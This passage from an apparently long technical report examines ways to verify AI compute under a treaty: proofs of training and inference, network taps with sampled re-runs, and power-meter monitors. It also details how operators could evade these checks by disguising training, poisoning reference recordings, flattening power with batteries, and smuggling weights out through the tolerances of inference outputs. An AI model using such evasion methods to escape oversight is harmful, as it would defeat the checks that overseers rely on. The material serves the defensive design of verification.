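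Proving a fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to the company's language model, its 6,000 chips would need about 83 years to prove one month of training. It would probably take longer, because ordinary training changes all the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs, which take 17 to 31 seconds per step. It combines the proofs for a whole run into a single proof that a laptop can check in under 0.2 seconds. However, Xia and colleagues list the size of its model as not reported.

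### Proving a sample of answers

Proving inference looks more practical. In Xia and colleagues' own measurements, proving one pass through a model with 7 billion parameters took roughly 250 to 340 times as long as the pass itself. A company could not bear that expense for every answer, but *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes an arrangement in which it answers users immediately and later proves only the answers an auditor selects. If the auditor picked one answer in 10,000 and each proof took 300 times the original computing, the proofs would add 3% to the company's computing costs.

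Proofs may also come to require less computation. The vendor Attestable claims to prove 53 tokens per second on a single H100 for a version of Google's Gemma with 31 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues include this claim in their review but note that it comes from a company blog post that was not peer reviewed. If the claim is true, operators could prove some answers several times faster than people can read them.

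A proof of inference gives a verifier only limited information about what the chips did. The systems that Xia and colleagues measured convert a model's weights to whole numbers or similar formats before proving anything. If the company answers its users with the ordinary version, the proof covers a slightly different calculation, and the verifier may have to allow for small differences between the two answers, which would bring back a tolerance. Gong and colleagues also show that a verifier cannot tell from a valid proof how much computing the provider did, because a provider can design a supposedly large model so that a much smaller calculation gives the same answers. A verifier who estimated the chip-hours behind each answer from the model's declared size could therefore credit the company with work that its chips never did.

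Generating proofs also takes computing time. If the company does this on its accelerators, it must declare that time too, and the verifier must check that the chips were really used to generate proofs.

### Proving a property of the finished model

Some rules are about what a model can do or what data it learned from, and a verifier may be able to check these without a proof of every training step. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which the provider commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then ask for the result of any calculation on the data or the model. ZkAudit still requires the initial proof of training, which takes a lot of computation.

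Liang and colleagues' protocol leaves that proof out. The auditor first decides what to measure, such as how well the model predicts text or how it responds to harmful requests. The developer then commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test questions only after that, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves what score the committed model achieved. The amount of computation this takes does not depend on how long the training took. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof took 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check, though the experiments covered only the model's main operations and not the complete protocol.

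This could help a verifier enforce a limit on dangerous abilities. It would do little to support the company's claim that 6,000 chips spent a month on training, because a model from last year would get the same score.

It also could not rule out simulated minds without an agreed test for them. Proofs of a program's execution are more useful in principle. The method works for any calculation that someone can write as equations, so the company could commit to its weather program, let reviewers examine it, and later prove that particular forecasts came from it. But the systems described here are for neural networks, and a proof for a large physical simulation might well be just as slow.

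### Proof-of-useful-work

Other methods are meant to show how much work a computer did. In Bitcoin's version, proof-of-work, computers try numbers until one gives a hash that starts with enough zeros. If the rules require z zero bits, this takes 2^z attempts on average. Anyone can check the winning number by computing one hash, and a steady supply of winning numbers is good evidence of a large amount of computing.

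The hashes have no other use, and Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate that Bitcoin uses around 120 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Proof-of-useful-work would replace the hashes with useful calculations, such as training a model. A good scheme must be secure against cheating, require little computation to check, and set tasks of predictable difficulty. Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier schemes based on machine learning do not meet all three requirements. For example, some require participants to show that their finished model reaches a certain accuracy, but nobody can predict how much computing that will take.

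A participant can also collect credit for old work by submitting a problem it has already solved. Assigned seeds help because the old solution came from different random choices, so the participant would have to train again. A verifier would need the same protection against a company that reused last year's model.

If such a scheme worked at the scale of a data center, it could establish the minimum amount of computing the company did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that this is a lower bound on the declared work only. If there is evidence that the company's chips did at least 4 million chip-hours of training, they could still have done another 3 million of something else.

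### Work outside the proof

Kimpson and colleagues separate the problem of confirming declared work from that of limiting hidden work. They study how much hidden work a power meter can rule out, and assume that the declared work took place. Proofs of training address that assumption, but they depend on the operator's cooperation, and no operator will volunteer a proof of a workload that it wants to hide.

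Even if the company proves beyond doubt that it trained its language model, the proof does not cover the 1,000 weather chips or any chips in another building. It also doesn't show that the training took the full 30 days. If the company finished in 20, all 6,000 chips would have been free for the other ten days, a total of 1.44 million chip-hours.

Asking for a hash of the weights every hour would not expose this, because the company could train ahead and release the hashes on schedule. The verifier could instead issue a new random number each hour and require the training program to use it when choosing the next batches of data. The company could not train ahead without knowing the number, so the proof would show roughly when each part of the training took place. It still would not show where the training took place, so the company could train the model on undeclared chips while the 6,000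 declared chips ran simulated minds, and every proof would be valid.

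## Can a verifier re-run what the operator says it ran?

The proofs of training in the last section could all be valid even if the work took place on other machines. A verifier can tie work to a particular group of chips by monitoring the data that passes through the cables connecting them to the outside world. If it has a fingerprint of all the data that went in and came out, it can later pick some outputs at random, repeat the computation on the recorded inputs and see whether the results match. Researchers can already check language models' answers this way, but the complete system a treaty would need is still only a design.

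The fullest plan is a 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, in which Cankaya describes a system for two rival states and asks experts to point out its mistakes. As in the design from the first section, devices on the cables, called network taps, give the verifier only hashes of the traffic. When the verifier challenges a sample, the operator reveals the data only to the auditing environment, a small, sealed group of computers in the operator's own building.

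Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because each relies on its own and checks what the other side's chips send out. The only parts both sides must trust are a few simple ones, such as optical splitters, which send the same light down two fibers. The simplest kind is made of fused glass cores, so an inspector can check it under a microscope.

### One request from capture to verdict

Suppose that a user sends a prompt to one of the company's 3,000 inference chips. The chip belongs to a pod, a group of a few hundred chips that can communicate with the outside world only through tapped cables. The taps work all the time and do not single out any request:

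1. The prompt enters and the answer leaves on a tapped cable, along with other users' traffic, file transfers and maintenance commands.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in blocks, without separating one message from the next.
3. The hashes leave on a fiber that splits, so that both parties receive the same copy. Each party notes the time of arrival itself, because a timestamp from the tap could carry hidden information in its last digits.
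4. The company computes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
5. The company stores the traffic and writes a manifest that says which hashes belong to which prompt, answer or file.

Weeks later, the verifier happens to choose the hashes that cover this answer:

1. The verifier sends its challenge into the auditing environment over a one-way link.
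2. The company supplies the stored traffic, the manifest entry and whatever else the computers need to repeat the work, such as the model's weights.
3. At least three computers, trusted respectively by the company, the verifier and a third party, reassemble the message and check it against the manifest and the hashes.
4. Each computer has the model process the prompt again and compares the result with the recorded answer.
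5. Each computer checks whether the work was permitted, for instance whether the model is on an approved list.
6. The computers compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree.
7. Both parties receive the verdict. If all is well, it may consist of nothing more than the challenged hashes.

Re-running a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex to secure fully. Cankaya therefore proposes using a small, secure processor to control each one. The processor gives the chip the inputs but not the company's answer, so a compromised chip cannot pass the check by copying it.

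### Cost, secrecy and working parts

Cankaya wants a system that fits existing AI hardware and takes weeks or months to deploy. It should cost less than 10% as much as the machines it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the upfront cost of tapping a data center's links to the outside world at under 0.01% of the data center's cost. The auditing environment, shielding and guards would add to that.

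The verifier must learn nothing beyond the agreed verdict. This is hard to guarantee because the verifier's own computer handles the company's secrets inside the auditing environment, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. The computer could, for example, leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others, so the parties would have to agree in advance on how many such faults to tolerate. Leaks from the company's chips to the company are less critical, since a channel of a few bits per second is too slow to get most useful results out. The verifier still has to block radio and power-line signals that could bypass the taps.

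Several parts already exist. According to Cankaya, the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to tap and timestamp its network traffic, and researchers at Rice University have built a switch that removes hidden messages from the headers and timing of network packets. The engineering firm Amodo Design is investigating which taps would suit AI data centers. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their own tapping device in software at about 39 megabits per second, while one cable at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits per second. The Rice switch reached that speed, so closing the gap looks like an engineering problem. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Attackers would then need to test it. They do not try to solve the separate problem of guarding the building.

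### Six layers and a shared data center

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. A full version of any one could verify compliance by itself, and several together would compensate for each other's weaknesses.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records made by the chip | Untrusted suppliers, and insecure chips that may need replacing |
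| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, compared with re-run work | Needs new sensors and separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Accomplices may lie well |
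| National intelligence | Spying, including on communications | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Cankaya's plan belongs mainly to the second layer, although it starts with the cables to the outside world instead of those between chips. The last three layers could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues give no date for the first three. One open problem for network taps is how to confirm from the data between chips that a cluster ran only the declared workload.

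Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme also has two parts: special-purpose hardware in each data center, and a "mutually verified data center" that checks confidential data without revealing it. The second part does the same job as the auditing environment, but both states would have to satisfy themselves that the same facility is secure. Cankaya avoids this by letting each side bring its own computer.

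Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can spread training over many small data centers and that a treaty must cover military secrets. A less demanding agreement might be ready sooner. But Cankaya's "weeks or months" is a requirement for installing the system, not a forecast of when it will be ready. A few years seems more realistic for a design that nobody has yet tested against attacks in a laboratory.

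### Why a second run gives different numbers

The auditing environment has to determine whether two answers match. As with training, the order of additions affects the result because chips round intermediate results. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

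During inference, the order in which a chip adds numbers depends partly on how busy the server is. Servers process several users' prompts together in a batch, and the software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. For models that turn a text into a list of numbers, *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports that changing the batch size on a GPU changed individual numbers in the list by up to about 0.0000001 at 32-bit precision and 0.0001 at 16-bit precision. Different types of chip also add numbers in different groupings.

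Such differences rarely matter, but a language model writes one token at a time, and when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can decide which one it picks. All the text after that token may then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

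### Checking an answer within a tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by having the verifier run the operator's finished answer through the model and check, for each token, whether the model would have chosen the same one given the text so far. This is often three to five times faster than generating the answer again, because the chip can process many tokens at once. Services usually add randomness to the choice of tokens, so the operator and verifier also use the same random seed.

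In their tests, over 98% of tokens matched. When a token differs, the verifier calculates how far the operator's choice was from winning:

δ = (ℓ_v + T × g_v) − (ℓ_c + T × g_c)

Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is a random number produced from the shared seed, and T is the temperature, which sets how much the randomness affects the choice. The subscript v marks the token the verifier chose, and c marks the one the operator claims. If the tokens match, δ is zero. If rounding changed the choice between two nearly tied tokens, δ is small, but a different model will produce larger values. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs.

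Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, focusing on thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. If an operator secretly stored the weights in a cruder, 4-bit format to save computing, the method detected this almost perfectly within 300 tokens, about the length of a short answer. Detection typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens if the operator stored only the model's working memory of the conversation less precisely. If the operator also supplied compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit weights. But these fingerprints cannot show that the model wrote the text, because an operator could produce them by running any text through the model.

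The method works best when the verifier uses the same type of GPU and software as the operator. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed for differences between two types of GPU, the basic version could no longer reliably detect a slight change in the largest model's sampling temperature.

A tolerance also gives the operator room to hide messages. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who smuggles a model's weights out inside ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from its results that checking with a shared seed leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs that each write 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to get a one-terabyte model out in under three days. The company's 3,000 inference chips would need about five months at the same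 rate per chip. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes judging operators directly by how much information their outputs could hide, which shrinks as a permitted computation predicts those outputs better.

### Removing the tolerance

Most of the variation is not random. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got exactly the same numbers from repeated runs with the same type of GPU, software, number format, batch size and division of the model among chips. The only exceptions were a few programs that add partial results in whatever order they arrive. Of the things an operator would have to record, only the batch size changes during normal service, and it is one whole number per pass through the model.

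The verifier does not need the same GPUs as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four types of NVIDIA GPU, including the A100 and H100. Most tests covered separate parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, but one covered a complete pass through it. The program is a proof of concept and is not built for speed.

Another solution is to make the results independent of batch size. An early version of this reduced output by about 20%, but the AI company DeepSeek claims its own version adds minimal overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the popular inference programs vLLM and SGLang have adopted the approach. *MarginGate* (2026) describes a variant that uses less computation because it double-checks a token only when the two leading candidates are close. In tests where the software always picked the most likely token, this gave repeatable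 answers while checking 15% to 19% of the steps.

Keeping results dependent on batch size may make hidden work easier to find. Suppose the company reports a batch of eight prompts but secretly processes twelve. The extra four will often change the rounding in the other eight answers, and then an exact re-run with a batch of eight will not match. Software that gives the same result for every batch size would remove this clue.

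The clue is not completely reliable even without such software. Cankaya found that neighboring batch sizes sometimes give identical numbers, and that batch size stopped affecting them when the model was reading texts longer than about 4,000 tokens. A separate program that ran between batches would presumably leave no trace in the answers.

### A fault or a violation

*If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of this kind of system, describes one that would run thousands of audits a day. At that rate, false alarms become a serious problem. If the verifier audits 1,000 answers a day, one answer in 1,000 is false, and the method wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, the verifier will find about one false answer a day and raise about ten false alarms. It can reduce false alarms by combining evidence from more tokens or tolerating larger differences, but a looser tolerance will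 miss some small violations.

Exact re-runs would prevent false alarms caused by rounding. *EigenAI* (2026) also argues for them in commercial disputes, because the parties can settle a dispute with a simple equality test only if every bit is reproducible. False alarms could still occur if a cosmic ray flips a bit in a chip's memory or the auditing software has bugs.

Cankaya distinguishes three ways an audit can go wrong. If the company cannot produce data that matches the hash, it has failed the challenge. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different answer, the company may have given false details or run something else, or the equipment may be faulty. If the computers in the auditing environment disagree with each other, they release no verdict, and an investigation begins.

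Statistics on normal hardware failures help the verifier tell accidents from cheating. Based on Meta's experience of training a large model, Cankaya and colleagues assume one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. The company's 10,000 chips would then have about 144 failures in the month. If the company reported 1,500, the verifier would have good reason to ask why. The company could fake failures within the normal range to send hidden messages, but each failure could carry at most about 13 bits, so it could send fewer than 2,000 bits in the month.

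Cankaya wants the parties to test the system beforehand to learn its usual false alarms, and to agree on a series of increasingly revealing checks that contin”s until they can attribute an alarm to error or malice. They might first repeat the audit, then draw more samples from the same servers, and finally inspect the hardware. A random fault is unlikely to recur in the new samples, whereas a hidden workload that ran for weeks would probably appear in them. The parties also need to decide which software is legitimate. When Karvonen and colleagues ran their largest model with a second legitimate inference program, its results differed from the first program's by about as much as the results of one violation they were trying to detect.

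Without such an agreement, the company can blame every anomaly on a malfunction. If only a quarter of detected violations lead to a penalty, a 95% chance of detection deters no better than a 24% chance would if every detected violation were penalized. If the verifier instead treats every fault as a deliberate violation, the agreement may soon collapse. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

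### Work that never crosses a tap

Re-running samples can show that the recorded outputs came from permitted work. But as the first section explained, taps on the outside cables do not prevent hidden computing, and simulated minds can run without sending out any results.

The program and its starting data could already be on the machines when the verifier installs the taps. The company could also hide them in incoming traffic, since Cankaya and colleagues do not limit how much hidden information can enter. Once loaded, a self-contained simulation could run for months without sending or receiving anything.

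If the company gave a whole pod of 300 chips to the simulation, the verifier would notice that a pod declared to be answering prompts was answering none. The company could hide the simulation better by running it for part of each pod's time and claiming that demand was low. Cankaya suggests comparing each pod's output with what its hardware could have produced, but the research on how to do this is still unpublished. The verifier could also look for the undeclared work by measuring power and memory, which the next two sections cover.

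Taps on the cables inside the data center could detect a simulation spread over many servers. These cables carry far more data, so Cankaya expects the verifier would have to sample the traffic at random. But if each simulated mind fit on one server, it might not need those cables either.

The verifier could re-run some of the forecasts produced by the 1,000 weather chips. Small rounding differences grow quickly in a weather simulation, so the re-run would have to be exact, but Cankaya's program imitates only language models. Even an exact match would not show that the forecasts needed all 1,000 chips.

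The verifier can re-examine the stored traffic as software improves, so if somebody invents a test for simulated minds, the verifier could apply it to models the company declared years earlier. A simulation that never used a tapped cable would leave no traffic to examine, but the people who installed it would know about it. Whistleblower programs and interviews may therefore be the most likely of the six layers to expose it.

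## How much undeclared work could a power meter miss?

A simulation that never uses a network cable still needs electricity, so a verifier could put its own meter on the power supply to look for undeclared computing. Researchers published several studies of this idea in 2026, and their results seem at first to conflict because they concern different things. One experiment tested whether a monitor could detect a different kind of work from what was declared, and the monitor caught every episode of hidden training, usually within seconds. A calculation based on another set of measurements dealt with the amount of hidden work. It found that a power meter could miss more than the chip could do in the whole period at its declared settings.

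### A probe around the power cable

A separate meter is appealing because its reading, unlike the chip's own, doesn't pass through anything the operator controls. *PowerAlert* (2017), a system that checks whether a computer is running the right software, took this approach with a current sensor around the processor's supply line. Baker and colleagues propose using power meters in data centers to estimate the total computing, so that the verifier can check whether the declared work adds up to that total.

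An operator can influence a power meter's readings only by changing what the chips physically do or by adding equipment between the chips and the meter. Verifiers could fit meters to existing data centers without waiting for new chips, but they would have to protect the meters from tampering, which probably means keeping inspectors on site.

### Recognizing training

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, by Gargiulo and Kulp, tests whether a probe on the power cables can identify training. They clamped a Rogowski coil, which senses the magnetic field of a changing current, around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 GPU. They made five-second recordings at about 10 million readings a second.

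The first 930 recordings were of undisguised work. They covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three types of training, as well as 24 programs unrelated to AI and an idle chip. Gargiulo and Kulp reduced each recording to 30 features, such as how much of the signal lay in each frequency range and how regularly it repeated. One random forest separated AI from other computing, and another separated training from inference. The classifier was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen.

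The main sign of training in the power readings is the optimizer update, when the chip changes the model's weights at the end of a training step. During the update, the chip spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, so it draws less power than during the calculations before it. Inference has no optimizer update. The classifier did almost as well with 1/256 as many readings, so a verifier might not need such a fast instrument.

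Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and made 680 more recordings. To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, they left out a different one each time, trained it on the other three and tested it on the one left out. It detected at least 99% of the disguised training in three of the four cases. In the hardest case it detected only 48% to 88%, a statistical range across the 17 models. That disguise hid brief training updates in a long stream of ordinary inference. The updates took up about 1% of each recording, too little to change the averages the classifier used.

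They therefore added a rule that checks directly for the brief dip in power, which raised detection in the hardest case to at least 98%. This is encouraging, but they designed the rule after seeing which disguise had evaded the classifier, and they did not test an operator who knows about the rule. They also set its threshold so that it would cause no new false alarms on their own recordings, so the lack of new false alarms there is little evidence of how it would perform on other programs.

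Disguises slow training even when they work. The reduction in speed was between 28% and 69% in measurements on four of the models. The faster probe also seems to help detect disguised training, since a similar disguise worked better against Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which relied on the chip's own readings.

### Recognizing departures from permitted work

A classifier like this has to learn what prohibited work looks like. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an alternative in which inspectors get temporary access to the operator's chips and record the "signatures" of permitted workloads. A monitor later flags anything that departs from them. To evade the monitor, an operator must make hidden work look like the declared work, which is harder than making it look unlike training.

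In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this idea on an H200 with the same type of probe. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The test used 23.4 hours of recordings and a small language model with 168 million parameters.

The monitor works in three steps:

1. It learns what is normal from recordings of permitted work. It builds 500 random decision trees that keep splitting the recordings until each five-second window stands alone. An unusual window ends up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score.
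2. It sets a threshold from separate recordings of permitted work, such that 5% of those windows score above it.
3. It raises an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

The monitor was given no examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also ran it continuously over a day of recordings with 188 usable episodes of training, some only five seconds long, hidden among inference. It detected all 188. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the others was 3.0 seconds.

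During 8.8 hours of permitted work, the monitor raised one false alarm. At that rate, the company's 3,000 inference chips would set off about 340 false alarms an hour. The rate is uncertain because the chip ran inference for only 0.475 of the 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. The monitor raised no alarms during inference, but with so little data, the true rate during inference could be as high as six an hour per chip.

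The two approaches differ in what they need and in what an alarm means.

| | Recognizing prohibited work | Recognizing departures from permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings needed | Permitted work, prohibited work and likely disguises | Permitted work only |
| Meaning of an alarm | The chip is probably training a model. | The chip is doing something that the operator did not declare. |
| Response to undeclared work that is not AI | No alarm | Alarm |
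| Main weakness | Disguises and permitted workloads missing from the recordings | Recordings that leave out permitted work or include prohibited work |

The third row matters most if the verifier cannot describe the work it is looking for, as with simulated minds. When the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI, Kimpson's monitor signaled an alarm 99.8% of the time, while a classifier built to recognize AI training did not flag them. But the alarm doesn't identify the program. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but may have an innocent explanation.

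Classifiers can also fail on permitted work they have not seen. Kimpson built two classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and tested them on the new recordings. The classifier whose training data included disguises labeled every window of prompt reading as training. The one trained without disguises made this mistake in only 2.4% of windows, but it missed one of the hidden training runs completely. Differences in the equipment's sampling rate and filtering may explain part of the problem. A verifier who moves a classifier from one site to another may face similar differences.

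### When the reference recordings are wrong

The inspectors make their recordings on the operator's chips, so the operator could corrupt them. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures from silent ones. In a loud failure, the monitor raises so many alarms on permitted work that the verifier notices. For example, if inspectors forget to record an idle chip, the monitor is in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip is idle. In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden work and nothing seems wrong.

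A small amount of training in the recordings used to set the threshold can make the monitor miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to 340 windows of permitted work, which is a minute and a half of training in about half an hour of recordings. The threshold rose so far that the monitor no longer detected one of the hidden runs. It also flagged less of the permitted work, so the verifier would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

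An honest mistake can have the same effect. In another test, Kimpson included an idle chip in the recordings used to set the threshold but not in those used to train the monitor on normal activity. Idling therefore registered as unusual, which raised the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes.

The verifier can test its monitor by running some training on the chip and checking that the monitor flags it. This test exposed the honest mistake, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of the training. The 18 added windows would have gone unnoticed, because the monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary training and missed only a hidden run that closely resembled inference. Test runs therefore have to include work that closely resembles permitted work.

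Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings and make them over several sessions. A monitor trained on a few minutes of inference from one day flagged 29% of the inference on other days. A person standing next to a server cannot see what it is computing, so the inspectors would need another method, such as re-running sampled answers, to be sure that the recordings contain only permitted work.

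The company would also have to declare every workload in enough detail for inspectors to record it. That may be practical for 3,000 chips that run one inference program. On the 1,000 weather chips, each new version of the program could set off alarms until inspectors recorded it.

The experiment was an easy test in some respects. It used one chip and one small model, and the disguises did not adapt to the monitor or include the one that had given Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble. The margin was also thin. The monitor's threshold was 0.629, and the lowest score in the hidden run that most resembled inference was 0.658. Different reference recordings could have raised the threshold to as high as 0.641.

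### One meter for a whole building

Fitting probes to 10,000 chips would take a lot of work, so a verifier might prefer to put one meter on the building's power supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether such a meter could still detect training. In a large training run, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange their results, about once a second. Their power draw falls by around 30% during the exchange. Because the chips do this together, the whole building's power draw rises and falls too.

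The rhythm is not perfectly steady, because one overheated chip can slow all the others. The detector therefore cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one frame to the next. In simulations, it detected undisguised training in at least 96% of five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A meter taking two readings a second was enough.

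Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of disguise, assuming that the operator knew how the detector worked. Only one kind, which makes the rhythm extremely irregular, often succeeded. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of the windows. But a training run lasts for weeks, so the verifier can combine the evidence from many windows. For each window, it calculates p, the chance that permitted work would score at least as high, and then the factor

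1 / (2√p)

The alarm rule multiplies the factors from all the windows so far and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A window with p = 1% contributes a factor of 5, so five in a row are enough to raise the alarm. An ordinary window usually contributes a factor below 1. This rule caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The disguise also increased the computing needed for training, by 93% in an experiment that trained a model of 30 million parameters equally well.

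These results depend on simulated power data. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from published measurements, but they had to build the model of inference themselves and did not check it against real readings. An operator could also install batteries that recharge during each exchange and discharge during each calculation, so that the meter records a flat load. Data centers may install such equipment anyway to protect the electricity grid. To counter this, the verifier could place a meter between the batteries and the chips.

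In the running example, the company openly trains a model on 6,000 chips, so a meter on the whole building would show the rhythm of training even if the company were honest. The verifier would need separate meters for the inference and weather chips. Even then, this detector would find only synchronized training and would miss thousands of programs running independently, because they would have no common rhythm.

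### Why one reading fits many amounts of work

A verifier who wants to know how much computing took place might expect a power meter to give a direct answer, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson and colleagues show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* why it does not. They describe a chip's power draw as

P = rF + P₀

where P is the power, F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy that each operation takes, and P₀ is the overhead for everything else, such as cooling and current that leaks through the transistors. If the verifier knew r and P₀, it could calculate F from the meter reading. But both vary, and the operator can influence them.

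A chip uses energy mainly when its transistors switch, and the numbers it multiplies affect how many of them do. Multiplying random numbers causes much more switching than multiplying zeros. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues ran the same calculation on an NVIDIA A100 with different numbers and found that power differed by up to 67% (*Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, 2022). *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that the chip was about 4% slower with the numbers that made it draw more power. A verifier who judged by power alone would have wrongly concluded that it was doing more work.

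Kimpson and colleagues measured several influences on r on A100 chips. The format in which the chip stores numbers had by far the largest effect, a factor of 13.5 between 32-bit numbers and 8-bit integers. The factor was 1.88 for the values of the numbers and only 1.04 for their location in memory. The chip's voltage also matters, but they could not control it and estimated its effect at a factor of about 1.5. Across all their measurements, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

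Most of this range disappears if the verifier can confirm the format of the declared work, but even for the common 16-bit format, r varied between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. Suppose the meter shows 300 watts and the overhead is 80 watts, which leaves 220 watts for computing. With that same reading, the chip could be doing about 100 trillion operations a second at 2.19 picojoules each, or 200 trillion at 1.10 picojoules each.

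### The largest amount that could stay hidden

From this uncertainty, Kimpson and colleagues derive a limit on hidden work. Over a certain period, the chip's total energy use is

E = r_d × C_d + r_h × C_h + E₀

where C_d is the number of declared operations, C_h is the number of hidden ones, r_d and r_h are the average energy per operation for each, and E₀ is the overhead. The verifier is assumed to know C_d from other checks, such as re-running samples. It doesn't know r_d exactly, only that it lies between r_min and r_max. To avoid accusing an honest operator, it must accept any total up to

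r_max × C_d + E₀,max

A cheating operator does the declared work as cheaply as possible, at r_min, keeps the overhead at its minimum, and uses the energy this saves for hidden work. Setting the actual total equal to the highest acceptable one gives

C_h = [(r_max − r_min) × C_d + (E₀,max − E₀,min)] / r_h

Kimpson and colleagues then divide by the number of operations that the chip could do in the whole period if it ran at full speed in the declared format. The result is β (beta), the largest hidden share of the chip's capacity that the meter cannot rule out. If h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, the energy limit on β becomes

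β = h × (r_max − r_min) / r_h + ΔP₀ / (r_h × F_max)

where ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead power and F_max is the chip's top speed. The second limit is time, because hidden work can run only while the declared work leaves the chip free:

β = (1 − h) × γ

The factor γ accounts for hidden work that uses a faster number format. An A100's top speed is twice as high with 8-bit integers as with 16-bit numbers, so γ = 2, and β can be larger than 1. The smaller of the two limits applies.

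In the measurements, the hidden operations that used the least energy took 0.51 picojoules each, and the overhead varied by 41 watts. With these values, the energy limit is about 2.14h + 0.26, which gives the following results for different levels of declared use.

| Share of capacity the declared work uses (h) | Largest hidden share (β) | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | Energy |
| 20% | 0.69 | Energy |
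| 42% | 1.16 | Energy and time equally |
| 70% | 0.60 | Time |
| 100% | 0 | Time |

The meter could miss the most hidden work when the company's declared work uses 42% of a chip's capacity. Hidden work could then fill the remaining 58% of the time at double speed, which equals 1.16 times the chip's capacity at normal speed. Above 42%, the meter doesn't lower the limit on hidden work that the verifier could calculate from the free time alone. A chip declared idle is easier to check, but uncertainty in the overhead could still hide work equal to 26% of capacity.

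The 1.16 figure overstates what a real operator could do, because it depends on the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work all occurring together. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also looked for a schedule that works in practice. They ran pairs of jobs with the same declared operations and nearly the same total energy. The honest job used numbers that take a lot of energy to process, then left the chip idle. The cheating job used numbers that take less energy and put the energy saved into hidden work. The most hidden work that passed the energy check was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, with declared work using about 22%. The worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, provided the measurements capture the full range of operating conditions.

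### What the additional checks assume

Kimpson and colleagues calculate how far β would fall if the verifier knew more. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

| Condition | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| The verifier has a trusted power reading and confirms the format of the declared work. | 1.16 |
| It re-runs the declared work to measure its energy use, and knows the chip's clock speed and where the data was stored. | 0.34 |
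| The hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads that the researchers measured. | 0.071 |
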